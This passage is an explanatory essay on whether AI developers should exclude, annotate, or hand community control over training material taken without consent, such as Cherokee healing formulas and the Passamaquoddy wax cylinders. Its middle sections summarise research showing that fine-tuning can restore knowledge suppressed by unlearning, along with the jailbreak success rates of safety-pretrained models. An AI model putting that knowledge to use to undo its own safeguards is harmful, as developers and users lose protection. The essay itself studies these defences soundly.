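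A developer can also filter documents by the licence or notice attached to them, as the Apertus team did for computer code. Mooney's book would pass any such test, because the only notices attached to it permit copying. The team planted passages from Project Gutenberg in the corpus, as a safe stand-in for copyrighted books, to measure how much the models memorised. They also trained with a method called the Goldfish objective, which skips the weight adjustment for some tokens (about 2 percent here) so that the model has gaps in any passage it might otherwise memorise. This strongly suppressed word-for-word recall, even of passages that the model saw 128 times. That may be enough for a newspaper worried about copying, but it does little for a healer who didn't want outsiders to know the contents.

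When documents have no label, a developer can train a classifier, a program that scores each document by how closely it resembles examples of what to remove. For the Cherokee formulas, engineers would have to be given sacred texts as examples of what to exclude, unless Cherokee experts did that part of the work, as the Pitjantjatjara did when they sorted Mountford's slides.

The last step is to find copies and quotations. Software can cut the book into overlapping runs of, say, fifty words and search the corpus for each one. This catches reposts and long extracts but misses new translations, paraphrases, short quotations and encyclopedia summaries. It also misses text written by an older model trained on Mooney, and developers now routinely add machine-written text to their corpora. The Pitjantjatjara Council had the same trouble with the 2,000 copies that Mountford's publisher had already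 sold.

### How well exclusion holds

The best evidence on whether a model stays ignorant of material left out of its training data comes from research on biological weapons. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing dangerous biology from a corpus would protect a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain.

The researchers started with 24,453 documents on the unwanted subject, used a language model to extract key terms, and flagged every document in their corpus that contained at least two of them. In the strictest version, they deleted everything flagged, 8.42 percent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36 percent in a shorter final phase. In a gentler version, they ran the final phase's flagged documents through a classifier, which judged many of them harmless, so they removed only 4.96 percent of that phase's documents.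 Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computation as training. They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text.

The filtered models scored much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about the removed subject, and no better than chance on one form of the test. They did about as well on everything else the team measured. The team then tried to teach them the subject by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the removed kind of text, but they remained resistant. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, had failed within several hundred steps at most.

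The filtered models could still use the information when it was supplied. The team wrote 1,000 questions, each with a passage containing the answer, and the models did well. A model that has never seen Mooney's book can likewise discuss a formula that a user pastes in or that it retrieves from Project Gutenberg. A developer that excludes the book from training would also have to exclude it from search, or the model could still retrieve it.

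O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. Other researchers found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to provoke into producing it. By this reasoning, filtering should suit the formulas, which are precise and rare. A capable model might work out a missing fact of virology from the rest of biology, but it could hardly deduce the words of a bear song.

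But the team removed a subject, while the consent argument is about removing a source. To make a model ignorant of Cherokee formulas, a developer would remove Mooney's text and all later detailed discussions of the formulas. To avoid using what Mooney took, the developer would remove only his text and copies of it, and the model might still learn the gist from others. The experiment is good evidence that the effect of removing a subject lasts, at least in models of that size, but much weaker evidence about removing a source. A model of 6.9 billion weights is small by 2026 standards, and the team itself wants larger trials.

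### After training

The only sure way to remove a text's effect on a model is to retrain the model from scratch without it. Training Apertus took up to 4,096 processors, and no developer will repeat such a run over one short book. In practice, a developer can leave the text out of the next model and block answers that reproduce it while the current one is in use.

Researchers have looked for a cheaper alternative to retraining, called machine unlearning, which adjusts a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain material. In one leading method, circuit breaking, the developer gathers a set of texts to remove and a set to keep. Further training then scrambles the model's internal activity on the first set while holding it steady on the second. To remove Mooney's formulas this way, the developer has to run them through the model again.

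O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking. Circuit breaking did as well in ordinary tests and, unlike filtering, stopped the model from using the forbidden information even when a passage supplied it. But fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text with no biology in it quickly restored the suppressed knowledge, while the filtered models still lacked it. Based on earlier research, the likely explanation is that fine-tuning puts a thin wrapper over a model's knowledge and leaves the knowledge underneath. Unlearning is useful to a company that keeps its weights private and controls any further training. It offers little for published weights, and nobody should tell a source community that an unlearned text is gone.

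The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has made companies destroy models. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage app maker it had accused of misleading users about face recognition and keeping photos from closed accounts. Everalbum had to delete the face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers and its subsidiary Kurbo agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy any algorithms derived from data on children under 13 that the Commission said they had collected without parents' permission.

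These orders address the complaint that using data rewards those who took it, because the companies lost what they had built as well as the data. Similar orders would not help Swimmer's descendants. The Commission acted against firms that had wronged their own customers, and a developer who downloads a public-domain book has deceived nobody. Destroying a general-purpose language model over a few formulas would also be far out of proportion, and the order could not delete copies of weights that had already been published. The threat of deletion is more useful as a reason to filter the data before training.

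### Whose words a filter removes

Supporters of open training object that a consent filter silences colonised people a second time. Blocking Mooney's book would indeed remove the healers' own words but leave settlers' stories, encyclopedia entries and the websites of people selling "Cherokee wisdom". The condescension in those sources would also remain, because filters are bad at removing a general tendency spread over thousands of documents.

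Widening the filter to the whole subject, using key terms from Mooney, would also remove what Cherokee writers have freely published about their own medicine. The Cherokees would then have less say in what the model learned than with no filter at all.

Cherokee healers hid the words of these formulas even from their patients, so supporters of exclusion have a good argument that leaving the texts out of a chatbot does not silence the healers. To describe Cherokee medicine decently, the model needs willing Cherokee authors, and a developer can seek them out or pay them.

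The case for exclusion doesn't extend to the rest of Mooney's book. Swimmer also told Mooney stories, and he wanted strangers to know how much the Cherokees had known. The account of the bears meeting in council is not secret in the way a love charm is, and deleting both goes against part of what Swimmer asked for. The case fails altogether for records of people who had no say in whether they were heard. An asylum patient whose complaints survive only in the staff's case notes did not choose privacy, and a filter that drops the notes but keeps the superintendent's memoirs does not help the patient. Exclusion is a sound rule for secrets but a poor one for testimony, and a developer cannot always tell them apart without asking someone. How much models lose when this material is left out has to be measured.

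### The formulas and the post

Under the strict version of this view, a developer would remove the 1891 text of Mooney's book from the training data, along with its copies, long extracts and the 1932 volume of further formulas, and keep them all out of retrieval as well. A narrower version would remove the formulas but keep the myths and the story of how Mooney got the papers. Cherokee readers would need to decide which passages to remove, and the elders who sorted the manuscripts in Philadelphia showed that they can do this. Either way, the developer would have to accept that the model will learn the gist of some formulas from other people's books.

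The case for excluding the epilepsy post is stronger, since its author is alive, tried to take it back and loses something if it spreads, but the post is hard to find. The Apertus team's filter for personal data searched for email addresses, internet addresses and bank account numbers. Her post has none of these, though it gives her age, town and job. Applying robots.txt retroactively would exclude the post, even though it was crawled in 2021, if the forum had barred AI crawlers by the time the developer checked. It would not if the forum had closed or was too small to make the list of sites to check.

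A developer could apply the Apertus idea to individual pages rather than whole sites, by requesting each archived address again and dropping any page that has disappeared. That would catch her deletion, but it would send billions of extra requests to websites that already complain about bots, and it would discard a great many pages that vanished only because someone stopped paying for the server. Alternatively, the developer could leave out health support forums entirely. That would also exclude posts by patients who would have been glad to help a model learn about seizures. Supporters of exclusion accept this loss because those patients can still offer their posts, while she has no way of knowing that she ought to object.

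## The case for including it with its history attached

A developer who filters out an asylum's case notes loses the patients' complaints, but a model trained on the notes as they stand also learns the staff's opinions of the patients. A superintendent might write that a patient is deluded because she keeps complaining that the attendants hit her, and the model would learn his opinion as readily as anything else. Archivists, who have looked after records like this for generations, usually keep the file and tell readers who wrote it, about whom, and what power the writer had over her.

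### How archivists handle a bad record

Archivists call a record's origin and later history its provenance, and treat it as part of what the record means. They keep papers from one source together and write a guide to each collection that names the people or office behind it and explains how the archive got it. A reader will understand the word "deluded" in a patient's record differently if they know that the superintendent who wrote it could lock the patient up and was judging complaints about his own staff.

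Archivists also use these guides to correct insulting descriptions. Earlier cataloguers often gave files and photographs demeaning titles, or named the officer in a picture and nobody else. An archivist can change such a title, because a cataloguer wrote it, and keep the old wording on file for anyone who studies the catalogue. The words inside the document stay as they are. If the contents may distress people or be private to a community, the archivist places a warning before the document.

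The best argument for this practice is that hiding the evidence of a wrong usually helps whoever committed it. Gestapo officers burned their own records at the end of the Second World War to avoid prosecution. Anyone who knows that Mooney threatened Swimmer's pay knows it because Mooney's book survives. An explanation can also do something that a filter can't, since a note that names a settler's condescension might teach a model to recognise it. (Surgeons face a similar choice over an anatomical atlas whose makers used the bodies of people the Nazis had executed, and one survey asked them on what conditions they would use it.)

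In *Lessons from Archives*, Jo and Gebru (2020) were probably the first to set out the archivists' approach at length for machine learning. They open with a small example, a reprinted page from the December 1941 *Life* magazine that told readers how to distinguish Japanese from Chinese people by their features. Their caption gives the date and explains the hostility behind the page.

Jo and Gebru call the usual way of building datasets "laissez-faire" because engineers take whatever is already online. Archives choose more deliberately. At the Hoover Archives in California, whose staff Jo and Gebru interviewed, a mission statement defines the subject and a policy sets out what to look for. Archivists then judge whether each offered collection is worth taking. Staff go through the collections they accept folder by folder and may discard papers to protect someone's privacy. Archivists also record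 their decisions, which Jo and Gebru say is unheard of in machine learning.

They write about how to collect data better in future and do not argue that developers should train on coerced records. The case for including those records with an explanation extends their principles. Archivists have since taken up related questions. The review *AI in Archival Science* (2024) groups the earlier paper with four others on collecting and managing data, two of which concern Indigenous peoples' authority over it.

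### Where the history can go

A developer can attach the history to the dataset's documentation, the training text, or the model's answer, and each serves a different purpose.

In 2018 Gebru and other researchers proposed datasheets, in which the makers of a dataset answer standard questions, including how they gathered the data. An entry for Mooney's book could explain that he bought the formulas under pressure and that the healers set conditions. The next developer could then decide what to do, and a Cherokee official could find the entry and object. But the model isn't trained on the datasheet, so the datasheet changes a model only if somebody acts on it.

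Current documentation rarely goes this far. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues surveyed the tools for tracing where training data came from and whether anyone agreed to its use. In *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (2024), they found the tools inadequate and called for a common standard. According to *What Carries Forward?* (2026), researchers who audit finished corpora keep finding things that the general descriptions left out. In one widely used web corpus, they found unexpected sources and discovered that filters had disproportionately removed text associated with minorities.

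Mooney's book already contains its own history, because he tells it in the introduction. This helps a human reader who starts at page one. Developers usually cut long books into shorter stretches for training, however, so a love charm may reach the network without the story of how Mooney got it. A header on every stretch would keep the two together. For a bear song it might read:

> James Mooney of the US Bureau of Ethnology obtained this song from the Cherokee healer Swimmer in 1887 or 1888. Swimmer at first refused to share it. He gave in after Mooney threatened his paid work and appealed to his pride, but only on condition that nobody would discuss it in front of other Indians.

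Suppose a user then asks what Cherokee hunters sang to attract bears. A model that learned from the page without its header would probably answer as it would a question about sea shanties, giving the words if it had memorised them and a paraphrase if it hadn't. A model that learned from the page with its header might describe the song without reciting it, or recite it and add that a government collector had pressed the singer to give it up. These are guesses, and including the header doesn't determine which answer the user gets.

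The developer can also leave the training text alone and change how the model answers. With retrieval, software can place the header in front of each passage it fetches, so the model always has the history when it writes. Instructing the model to say who collected old ethnographic material, and how, takes less work and covers far more cases, but it works only if the model has learned the history or can look it up.

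### What happens when a model reads labels

The largest body of evidence on labelled training text concerns web addresses. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, 2025) put the name of the source website at the head of each document, so that the network could distinguish a biography of Apple's Tim Cook from a joke about him. They dropped the labels for the last 10 percent of training, because a model that had seen only labelled text did badly without labels. A model with 1.6 billion weights trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 percent on ten standard tests. A model trained without labels scored 55.7 percent on the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to match the labelled model.

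The labels also let the researchers steer the finished model. When the prompt began with Wikipedia's web address, an automatic classifier rated the model's writing much less toxic than when the prompt had no address. With the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for abuse, the model scored 53.6 percent on a test of common sense, compared with 60.9 percent with the address of a trivia site.

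The next experiment weakens this case for headers. Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string of characters, and the model did exactly as well on the ten tests. Seeing which documents belonged together helped the model, but the meaning of the label added nothing measurable. A header in full sentences might still teach a model facts, as any other text does, but this experiment provides no evidence that it would.

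Gao and colleagues let the model read the labels but didn't train it to predict them, because predicting them slightly lowered its scores. A developer who wanted a model to be able to tell Swimmer's story would have to train it to predict the header as well as the text.

Later papers narrow the finding. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with web address labels on 60 billion tokens matched an ordinary model trained on 100 billion, but labels for quality or broad topic made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that only fine-grained labels speed up training. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), which used artificial languages, reports that labels improved performance on tasks with long prompts but not on those with short ones. If these results carry over to labels about a collection's history, marking a million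 pages "colonial-era document" would do little, and a specific account of each collection might do more. But someone would have to write those accounts, and they might not help with the short questions that make up most of what people ask chatbots.

### Keeping the offensive text

An archivist who keeps a demeaning document is betting that readers handle prejudice better when they have seen it and know what it is. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested something similar on language models. They trained models of about a billion weights on a fixed amount of clean web text, plus 4chan posts in amounts ranging from 0 to 25 percent of the corpus.

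Without intervention, models trained on more 4chan data produced more abusive text. On a set of prompts about minority groups, the model whose training data was 10 percent 4chan scored 49.5 out of 100 for toxicity, compared with 41.4 for the model trained without it. Li and colleagues then shifted the models' internal activity away from the pattern associated with abusive text as the models generated responses. A small shift lowered the 4chan model's score to 16.3 but the other model's only to 36.3. They think that a network trained on many examples of abuse forms a more distinct internal representation of it, which engineers can suppress without disturbing much else. The advantage shrank when the share of 4chan data rose above 10 percent, and larger shifts damaged the models' general language ability.

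For comparison, they tried an earlier method that labels each training text as toxic or harmless in a plain opening sentence. This method is the closest in form to Mooney's header. When the prompt began with the sentence for harmless posts, toxicity fell from 41.4 to 19.0 on the first set of prompts, but only from 31.2 to 30.1 on a second set.

Li's result supports keeping a settler's insults in the corpus, provided the developer then steers the model away from them. It is much less informative about consent, because coercion, unlike abuse, usually doesn't show in the words. A bear song reads the same whether the healer gave it freely or under threat, so the model can learn the difference only from the header.

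### Rewriting the record

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, went further and had a language model rewrite harmful text to include context. Classifiers scored web pages from 0 (harmless) to 5. Pages scoring 1 to 3 became lectures, podcasts and conversations that explained why the subject was sensitive. Pages scoring 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and the team also turned those dialogues into moral lessons.

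Researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of data, fine-tuned each on school mathematics to see whether its safety training would last, and measured how often it complied with harmful requests.

| Training text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the harmless pages | 43.8% |
| Harmless pages and rewritten ones | 33.6% |
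| The same, with refusals added | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons added | 20.0% |

The second row offers some support for framing, since filtering alone did worse than no filtering. The rewritten pages brought the rate about ten points below filtering alone and five below the raw web. But more than half of the total improvement over filtering came from the refusals and lessons, which are closer to instruction than to context.

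Maini and colleagues print an example of a rewritten page that leaves out facts an archivist would keep. The original is the caption of a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. It says that two of the Black victims are still hanging, that the third is on the ground, and that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the new version, a child asks a parent about an old picture of people hanging from trees, and the parent talks about racism and treating everyone with kindness. The part they print omits the town, the year, the souvenirs and the fact that the dead men were Black. It also adds the trees, though the Duluth mob used a lamp post. The caption already contained the most damning facts, and a note beside it could have explained them. For this reason, archivists revise descriptions but leave the records unchanged.

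In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) designed a gentler version for out-of-copyright books and newspapers, most of them from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. They found that an ordinary toxicity filter misread old prose and treated words such as "army" as signs of toxicity. Their own classifier scores each passage from 0 to 3 on each of five measures: prejudice about race or origin, sex, religion, and disability, plus violence. A language model writes content warnings for passages with middling totals, which stay in the corpus, and rewrites passages totalling 7 or more. They do not report training a model on the result, so the work doesn't show whether the warnings help.

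Their system would not put a warning on the Cherokee formulas. A song for attracting bears contains no insults, so it would score close to zero.

All these experiments label a text's source, its subject or its offensiveness. Nobody appears to have published one that labels consent, by telling a model that people gave a text under pressure or in confidence and then checking whether the model treats it differently. The experiment would not be hard to run on small models, and the case for framing is much weaker without it.

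### What developers ask of their models

Developers could add a rule about such material to the documents they publish on how their models should behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* lists the first version's rules, which include respecting creators and their rights and protecting people's privacy. In the October 2025 version, *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI commits to safeguarding individuals' privacy "in their interactions with AI".

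None of these headings fits Swimmer well. He was not a creator in the sense copyright recognises, he is dead, and he never interacted with an AI. They fit the epilepsy patient a little better. The blogger thezvi says in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that the second version restricts sensitive personal data, though the model may still transform such data when a user supplies it. That exception would seem to apply if her colleague pasted in her post and asked for a summary.

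Anthropic relies more on judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) generally favours good values over strict rules, because rules often fail to anticipate every situation. It distinguishes people whose instructions the model should follow from people whose interests it should weigh, such as third parties in a conversation. One could extend the second group to Swimmer's descendants, though the opening chapters do not discuss material gathered without consent. A model trained on such principles may well handle a sacred formula tactfully, but a Cherokee reader could not look up in advance what it ought to do. Askell and colleagues accept that relying on judgment makes a model somewhat less predictable.

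### What a label can't do

A header does not make secret material secret again, and it may make things worse by showing the user which passages the healers most wanted to hide. Justice Muirhead banned Mountford's book despite its printed warning, and no warning could have resolved the Pitjantjatjara complaint that the wrong people would learn what was in it.

Supporters of framing can reply that an archive's catalogue often describes a folder that nobody may copy, as the one in Philadelphia does. A developer could likewise keep Mooney's introduction, his account of Swimmer and the animal stories, and replace each private formula with a note recording its existence, its purpose and who decides about access. The model would learn that Cherokee healers had a large written literature, and how the government obtained it, without learning the charms. This seems the best version of the view for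 the formulas, though its main step, leaving them out, comes from exclusion, and it also needs Cherokee readers, as exclusion does.

Somebody also has to write the label, and so far that has usually been the institution that ended up with the material. *Polytropos* (2026), a study of how AI models describe museum objects, calls museum labels "situated human accounts", meaning that someone wrote them from a particular position. The sample header above has this weakness because it relies entirely on Mooney's account, and Swimmer might have described the bargain quite differently.

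Jo and Gebru concede that selective collecting concentrates power in archivists, but answer that several layers of reviewers spread it more widely than a single engineer does. That is true, but the reviewers may all work for the same institution. At the scale of a training corpus, a machine will probably write the notices that explain the data's history. Arnett's team had people annotate fifteen passages as a standard, then used a language model to label two million. Communities can write their own notices, as some do with Traditional Knowledge Labels, but framing the data this way is close to giving communities control of it.

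The model may also learn the song but not its header. Training rewards only accurate prediction of the text, so it does not penalise a model for reciting a song whose header asks for discretion. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) concludes that source labels can inform a model but do not prove that it will act on them. The song will also appear elsewhere in the corpus, in reposts and quotations that carry no header.

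Maini and colleagues offer a partial remedy. In their full method, they scattered a warning marker randomly through each harmful passage, at a rate of 5 percent of its length, so that almost any fragment carried the warning. As the model wrote, software could look one token ahead and drop the continuations most likely to lead to the marker. When the markers were in the main training run, about 8 percent of harmful requests succeeded after the mathematics training, compared with about 30 percent when the team added them only during fine-tuning. This is good evidence that a developer should attach warnings early and often. But a marker used this way keeps the model off a subject altogether, which doesn't help an archivist who wants the history told.

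### A header for the epilepsy post

An honest header for the epilepsy post would note that a patient wrote it for other patients in 2021 and deleted it two years later. A developer who knew that would have no good reason to keep the post. The header would also be unkind to her, because every reader would learn that she regretted posting it.

In practice the developer would not know about the deletion, because the archived copy shows no sign of it. The developer could at most attach a general note that members of this forum wrote for one another and did not expect a wider audience. The note would be accurate and easy to add, and it might make a model more reluctant to repeat details, though no experiment has shown this.

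In their own case study, Jo and Gebru examined GPT-2, the 2019 predecessor of GPT-3. OpenAI trained it on 8 million documents that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three more upvotes than downvotes. Under that rule, a link in one modestly popular Reddit post would have been enough to include her post. Jo and Gebru found no screening for private data. They proposed a committee that includes subject experts to decide about sensitive material, and full-time staff who answer to a code of ethics.

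A committee that included an epilepsy nurse might keep the advice about medication and cut the ages, towns and jobs, or it might ask the forum's members for volunteers. Either would serve the patient better than a header, and both fit archival practice. Archivists normally close a living patient's file, often until long after the patient has died, rather than put it on the open shelves with an explanatory note.

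## The case for letting the source communities control access

Supporters of community-controlled access object to leaving these decisions to developers and archives, because they think the source communities should make them. A developer would still pick the members of a review committee that included an epilepsy nurse, and an archive picks its own reviewers. A developer who quietly deletes Mooney's book is also deciding what happens to the Cherokee formulas without asking any Cherokee.

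Advocates of community control argue that Mooney took away Swimmer's say over who could hear his formulas, which Swimmer had tried to protect by setting conditions. Swimmer kept the words, because Mooney gave him a blank book to copy them into. Deleting the text or adding a note about how Mooney got it doesn't restore that say, because whoever holds the copies still makes the choice. They want control handed to the community, just as a guardian who has mismanaged an adult's money should hand over the account rather than manage it more considerately.

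Source communities' authority must include the power to grant access as well as refuse it. Cherokee healers kept secrets, but they also passed formulas to one another, and hunters paid as much as five dollars for a bear song. A people that can only refuse has less power than its healers had in 1887. Community control can also widen access, as it did when the elders who went to Philadelphia in 2013 released manuscripts that the library had been restricting for no reason.

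### Where the principle is written down

First Nations in Canada set out principles for community control of data in 1998, after a history of outsiders gathering information about them without respecting their rights or interests. The principles are called OCAP, for ownership, control, access and possession, and the First Nations Information Governance Centre (2022) has looked after them since 2010. Ownership means that a First Nation owns its cultural knowledge and data collectively, much as a person owns personal information. Control covers every stage of collecting, using and sharing the data. Access means that First Nations can see information about themselves, whoever holds it. Possession means physical custody, which matters a good deal in disputes over AI because whoever runs the server can turn it off.

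The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in 2007. Article 31 gives Indigenous peoples the right to maintain, control, protect and develop their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, including medicines, oral traditions and literatures, along with the intellectual property in them. It also asks states to take effective measures to protect these rights. The Declaration is not a treaty, and Article 31 imposes no direct duty on companies.

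The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) apply the same idea to data. They were drafted at a workshop in Botswana in November 2018, according to ELOKA, a data service for Arctic communities, and the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published them in 2019. The University of Auckland's *CARE principles for Indigenous data* explains that collective benefit requires data systems that let Indigenous peoples benefit from the data, and that authority to control requires others to recognise their rights in the data and strengthen their power to govern it. Responsibility covers good relationships, the community's own skills, and its languages and worldviews. Ethics covers harm, justice and future use.

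The Global Indigenous Data Alliance wrote CARE to complement FAIR, an older set of principles under which scientific data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) describes FAIR as concerned with the attributes of the data themselves. The Project Gutenberg edition of Mooney's book does well by that standard, since anyone can find, open and reuse it. It does badly on the questions CARE adds about the people the data came from.

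The principle becomes harder to defend as the definition of Indigenous data widens. *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025), a draft study by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which advises the Human Rights Council, includes any information that is "about, from or may affect Indigenous Peoples". Read literally, that covers a newspaper's investigation of a tribal government, and few people would want that government to approve the article first. However, the Expert Mechanism warns that these rights cannot apply in the same way to every kind of data. A community's claim is strongest for what its own people sang, said, wrote or kept. The Cherokee claim to the formulas is therefore very strong, while the claim to Mooney's introduction, in which a US official describes his own conduct, is weak.

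### The Passamaquoddy recordings

The Passamaquoddy, an Indigenous people of Maine and New Brunswick, have applied the principle more fully than most. In March 1890 the anthropologist Jesse Walter Fewkes spent three days in Calais, Maine, testing Thomas Edison's phonograph before an expedition to the Southwest. Two men, Peter Selmore and Noel Joseph, did most of the singing and talking. Each wax cylinder held two or three minutes of sound, so Fewkes recorded only parts of songs and stories, along with some vocabulary.

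Accounts differ on how many cylinders there were. The Library of Congress' *Ancestral Voices* reports that Fewkes recorded thirty-six, that five were damaged, and that thirty-one remain in the Library's collection. The Library of Congress (2024) also gives thirty-one. The surviving cylinders are the oldest ethnographic field recordings known to survive.

It is hard to judge how freely the men took part. Fewkes, in *Contribution to Passamaquoddy Folk-Lore*, writes that most Passamaquoddies he met were "ready to grant their assistance" in preserving old stories. He also thanks a Mrs Brown of Calais for her "influence over the Indians". Anderson and Christen (2019), in *Decolonizing Attribution*, point out that the singers were wards of the state, that Indian agents reported on them to the governor, and that the state did not regard them as able to hold property. The singers seem to have consented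 to a different purpose while dependent on the state, and they could not have agreed to have their recordings put on a website.

Jane Anderson, who worked with the tribe on the recordings, explains in *From Creative Commons to Local Contexts* that the rights belonged to Fewkes because he had made them. The law gave the singers no rights, and the Passamaquoddy have none now, though only Passamaquoddy speakers can fully understand the recordings.

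The cylinders went to Harvard's Peabody Museum, which gave them to the Library of Congress in the 1970s. The Library was then copying about 9,000 Native American cylinders to tape, and during the 1980s its staff took cassettes to roughly a hundred tribal communities. This was how the Passamaquoddy learned of the recordings, and the Maine Secretary of State's *Passamaquoddy Wax Cylinder Recordings* says they also discovered that sacred material, including a funeral ceremony, had been open to the public for years. The sound was so poor that David Francis, the tribe's language specialist, could transcribe only four cylinders, according to Mukurtu's *Passamaquoddy People*.

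In 2015 the Library's engineers played the cylinders again on a modern machine called the Archéophone, then removed noise by computer. Anderson, Christen and a Library specialist took the new files to Calais in May 2016. When they played a two-minute recording that included a "Trading Song", an elder named Gracie Davis, whose sister had taught her the song, began to sing along, and others joined in. The visitors left all the files on hard drives with Donald Soctomah, the tribe's historic preservation officer. Davis later taught the song to a preschool class.

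The tribe also corrected the Library's information about the recordings. The catalogue listed some songs as "unidentified". Elders noticed a third voice on one cylinder, and the singer's name, Lacoute, was in Fewkes's field notes. He was the great-uncle of Molly Neptune Parker, one of the elders listening, who had never heard him before. In June 2018 the Library added his name to a record that had credited Fewkes.

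Soctomah told the Library in 2013 that he wanted a website where the tribe controlled its stories and language, "without any outside forces trying to take it over or commercialize it". Public Media Arts Hub's *Historic recordings of Maine's Passamaquoddy Tribe restored more than a century later* describes the resulting agreement, under which the Library would restore the sound and the tribe would decide what happened next. By February 2019 the partners had restored and transcribed three of the thirty-one cylinders. Bangor Daily News' *The first recorded Native American songs were captured in Calais in 1890* (2019) reported that most would stay off the internet because they were sacred. The tribe put a few on its own site.

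### What the tribe's labels allow

The tribe chose three Traditional Knowledge Labels for the recordings it shares. These are short notices that a community attaches to an item to tell outsiders how to treat it. Anderson and Christen started the project behind them, Local Contexts, in 2010. They first planned to write licences like those of Creative Commons, which let authors share their work on stated terms. But only a copyright holder can license a work, and the rights in most old recordings, photographs and manuscripts belonged to the collector or to nobody. A community can use a label without holding the copyright, because the label gives guidance and makes no legal claim.

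The Passamaquoddy Tribe adapted the labels and named them in its own language. The Library of Congress' catalogue entry for one cylinder, *Passamaquoddy numerals from 1 to 20*, shows all three labels.

| Label | Meaning | What it asks of users |
|---|---|---|
| Elihtasik | How it is done | Credit the Passamaquoddy, by individual name, people or tribe as appropriate |
| Ekehkimkewey | Educational | Use and share the material for education |
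| Ma yut monuwasiw | This is not sold | Make no commercial use, including any that brings profit to non-Passamaquoddy people |

Under these labels, a teacher can play the counting rhyme in class, with credit. A company that sells access to a chatbot should not train on the recording, because that use is commercial and a trained model will seldom credit the singer. It is less clear whether a university could use the recording to build a free speech recogniser. That might count as education, but a company might later build on the result and sell it. The Passamaquoddy Tribe gives an email address for anyone unsure whether a use is commercial, and in its statement on the labels it claims authority over the recordings "regardless of who is considered the 'legal owners'".

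The same catalogue entry lists a funeral song after the numbers and the days of the week. None of its labels limits who may listen, and the tribe consented to the online presentation. An outsider trying to be respectful would probably have guessed that the song should stay private, and a developer applying a careful exclusion rule would have removed it. On this view, the tribe's decision should override such guesses.

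### Labels and crawlers

A crawler cannot distinguish a label from other text on a page, and no law requires its operator to obey one. Anderson concedes that the labels "cannot restrict material", and the Library only "requests" in its entry that people follow them. Labels also cover only the copies they are attached to. Fewkes's 1890 article, which includes English versions of several stories and the words of a war song, has been free on Project Gutenberg since 2006, twelve years before the labels appeared in the Library's catalogue.

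This objection holds for labels, but it doesn't defeat the wider case. The Passamaquoddy label the recordings they are content for strangers to hear and protect the rest by keeping them offline, where no crawler can fetch them. The recordings a scraper could take from the Library also have limited value, because the singing is in a French-influenced dialect of 1890. To understand it, a developer would need people like Dwayne Tomah, the tribe's youngest fluent speaker, who has spent hours transcribing each cylinder for a panel of other speakers to check.

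Labels can also influence the people who write developers' data filters. They could search for the names of labels as easily as the Apertus team checked robots.txt files. This would take little work, and although it would catch few items because few carry labels, it would respect wishes that communities have already put in writing. A developer whose crawler had saved the words "This is not sold" could hardly claim not to have known.

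### Stronger forms of control

Mukurtu, the software behind the Passamaquoddy site, grew out of the archive that Christen helped build with Warumungu people in Australia. Communities use it to store and describe recordings and documents, and to set rules about who may see each one. The Library of Congress' *Native American Heritage Month* (2018) explains that Mukurtu passes to outside institutions, including the Library, only the data that the Passamaquoddy choose to share.

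A community that makes its own recordings can go further and license them. Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster, collected recordings of spoken Māori and built language tools from them. According to a United Nations transcript, an official of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology, told a panel in July 2026 that the licence keeps decisions about the recordings within the community and expressly prohibits their use for surveillance or discrimination. Unlike the Passamaquoddy, Te Hiku Media has rights in its recordings, so it can take a company that breaks the terms to court, if it finds out and can afford a lawyer. The licence is a good model for new material but offers little help with Mooney's book, whose copyright has expired.

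Access to old material depends largely on whoever holds it. In 2006 a group of Native and non-Native archivists, librarians and scholars drafted the Protocols for Native American Archival Materials, which urge archives to consult the communities their records came from and to respect their wishes about sensitive items. The protocols are voluntary, and the Society of American Archivists, the main professional body in the United States, did not endorse them until 2018.

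US law goes further for some objects. Revised regulations under the Native American Graves Protection and Repatriation Act took effect in January 2024. They require federal agencies, and museums that receive federal money, to obtain free, prior and informed consent from descendants, tribes or Native Hawaiian organisations before they allow exhibition of, access to or research on human remains and cultural items, which include funerary and sacred objects. The rule shows that a legislature can make consent a condition of access, even for things that a museum has held for a century. But it covers only the kinds of heritage the Act lists, and only when those institutions hold them. A tribe might argue that a healer's manuscript in a museum is a sacred object, but the rule would not cover the manuscript's text on Project Gutenberg.

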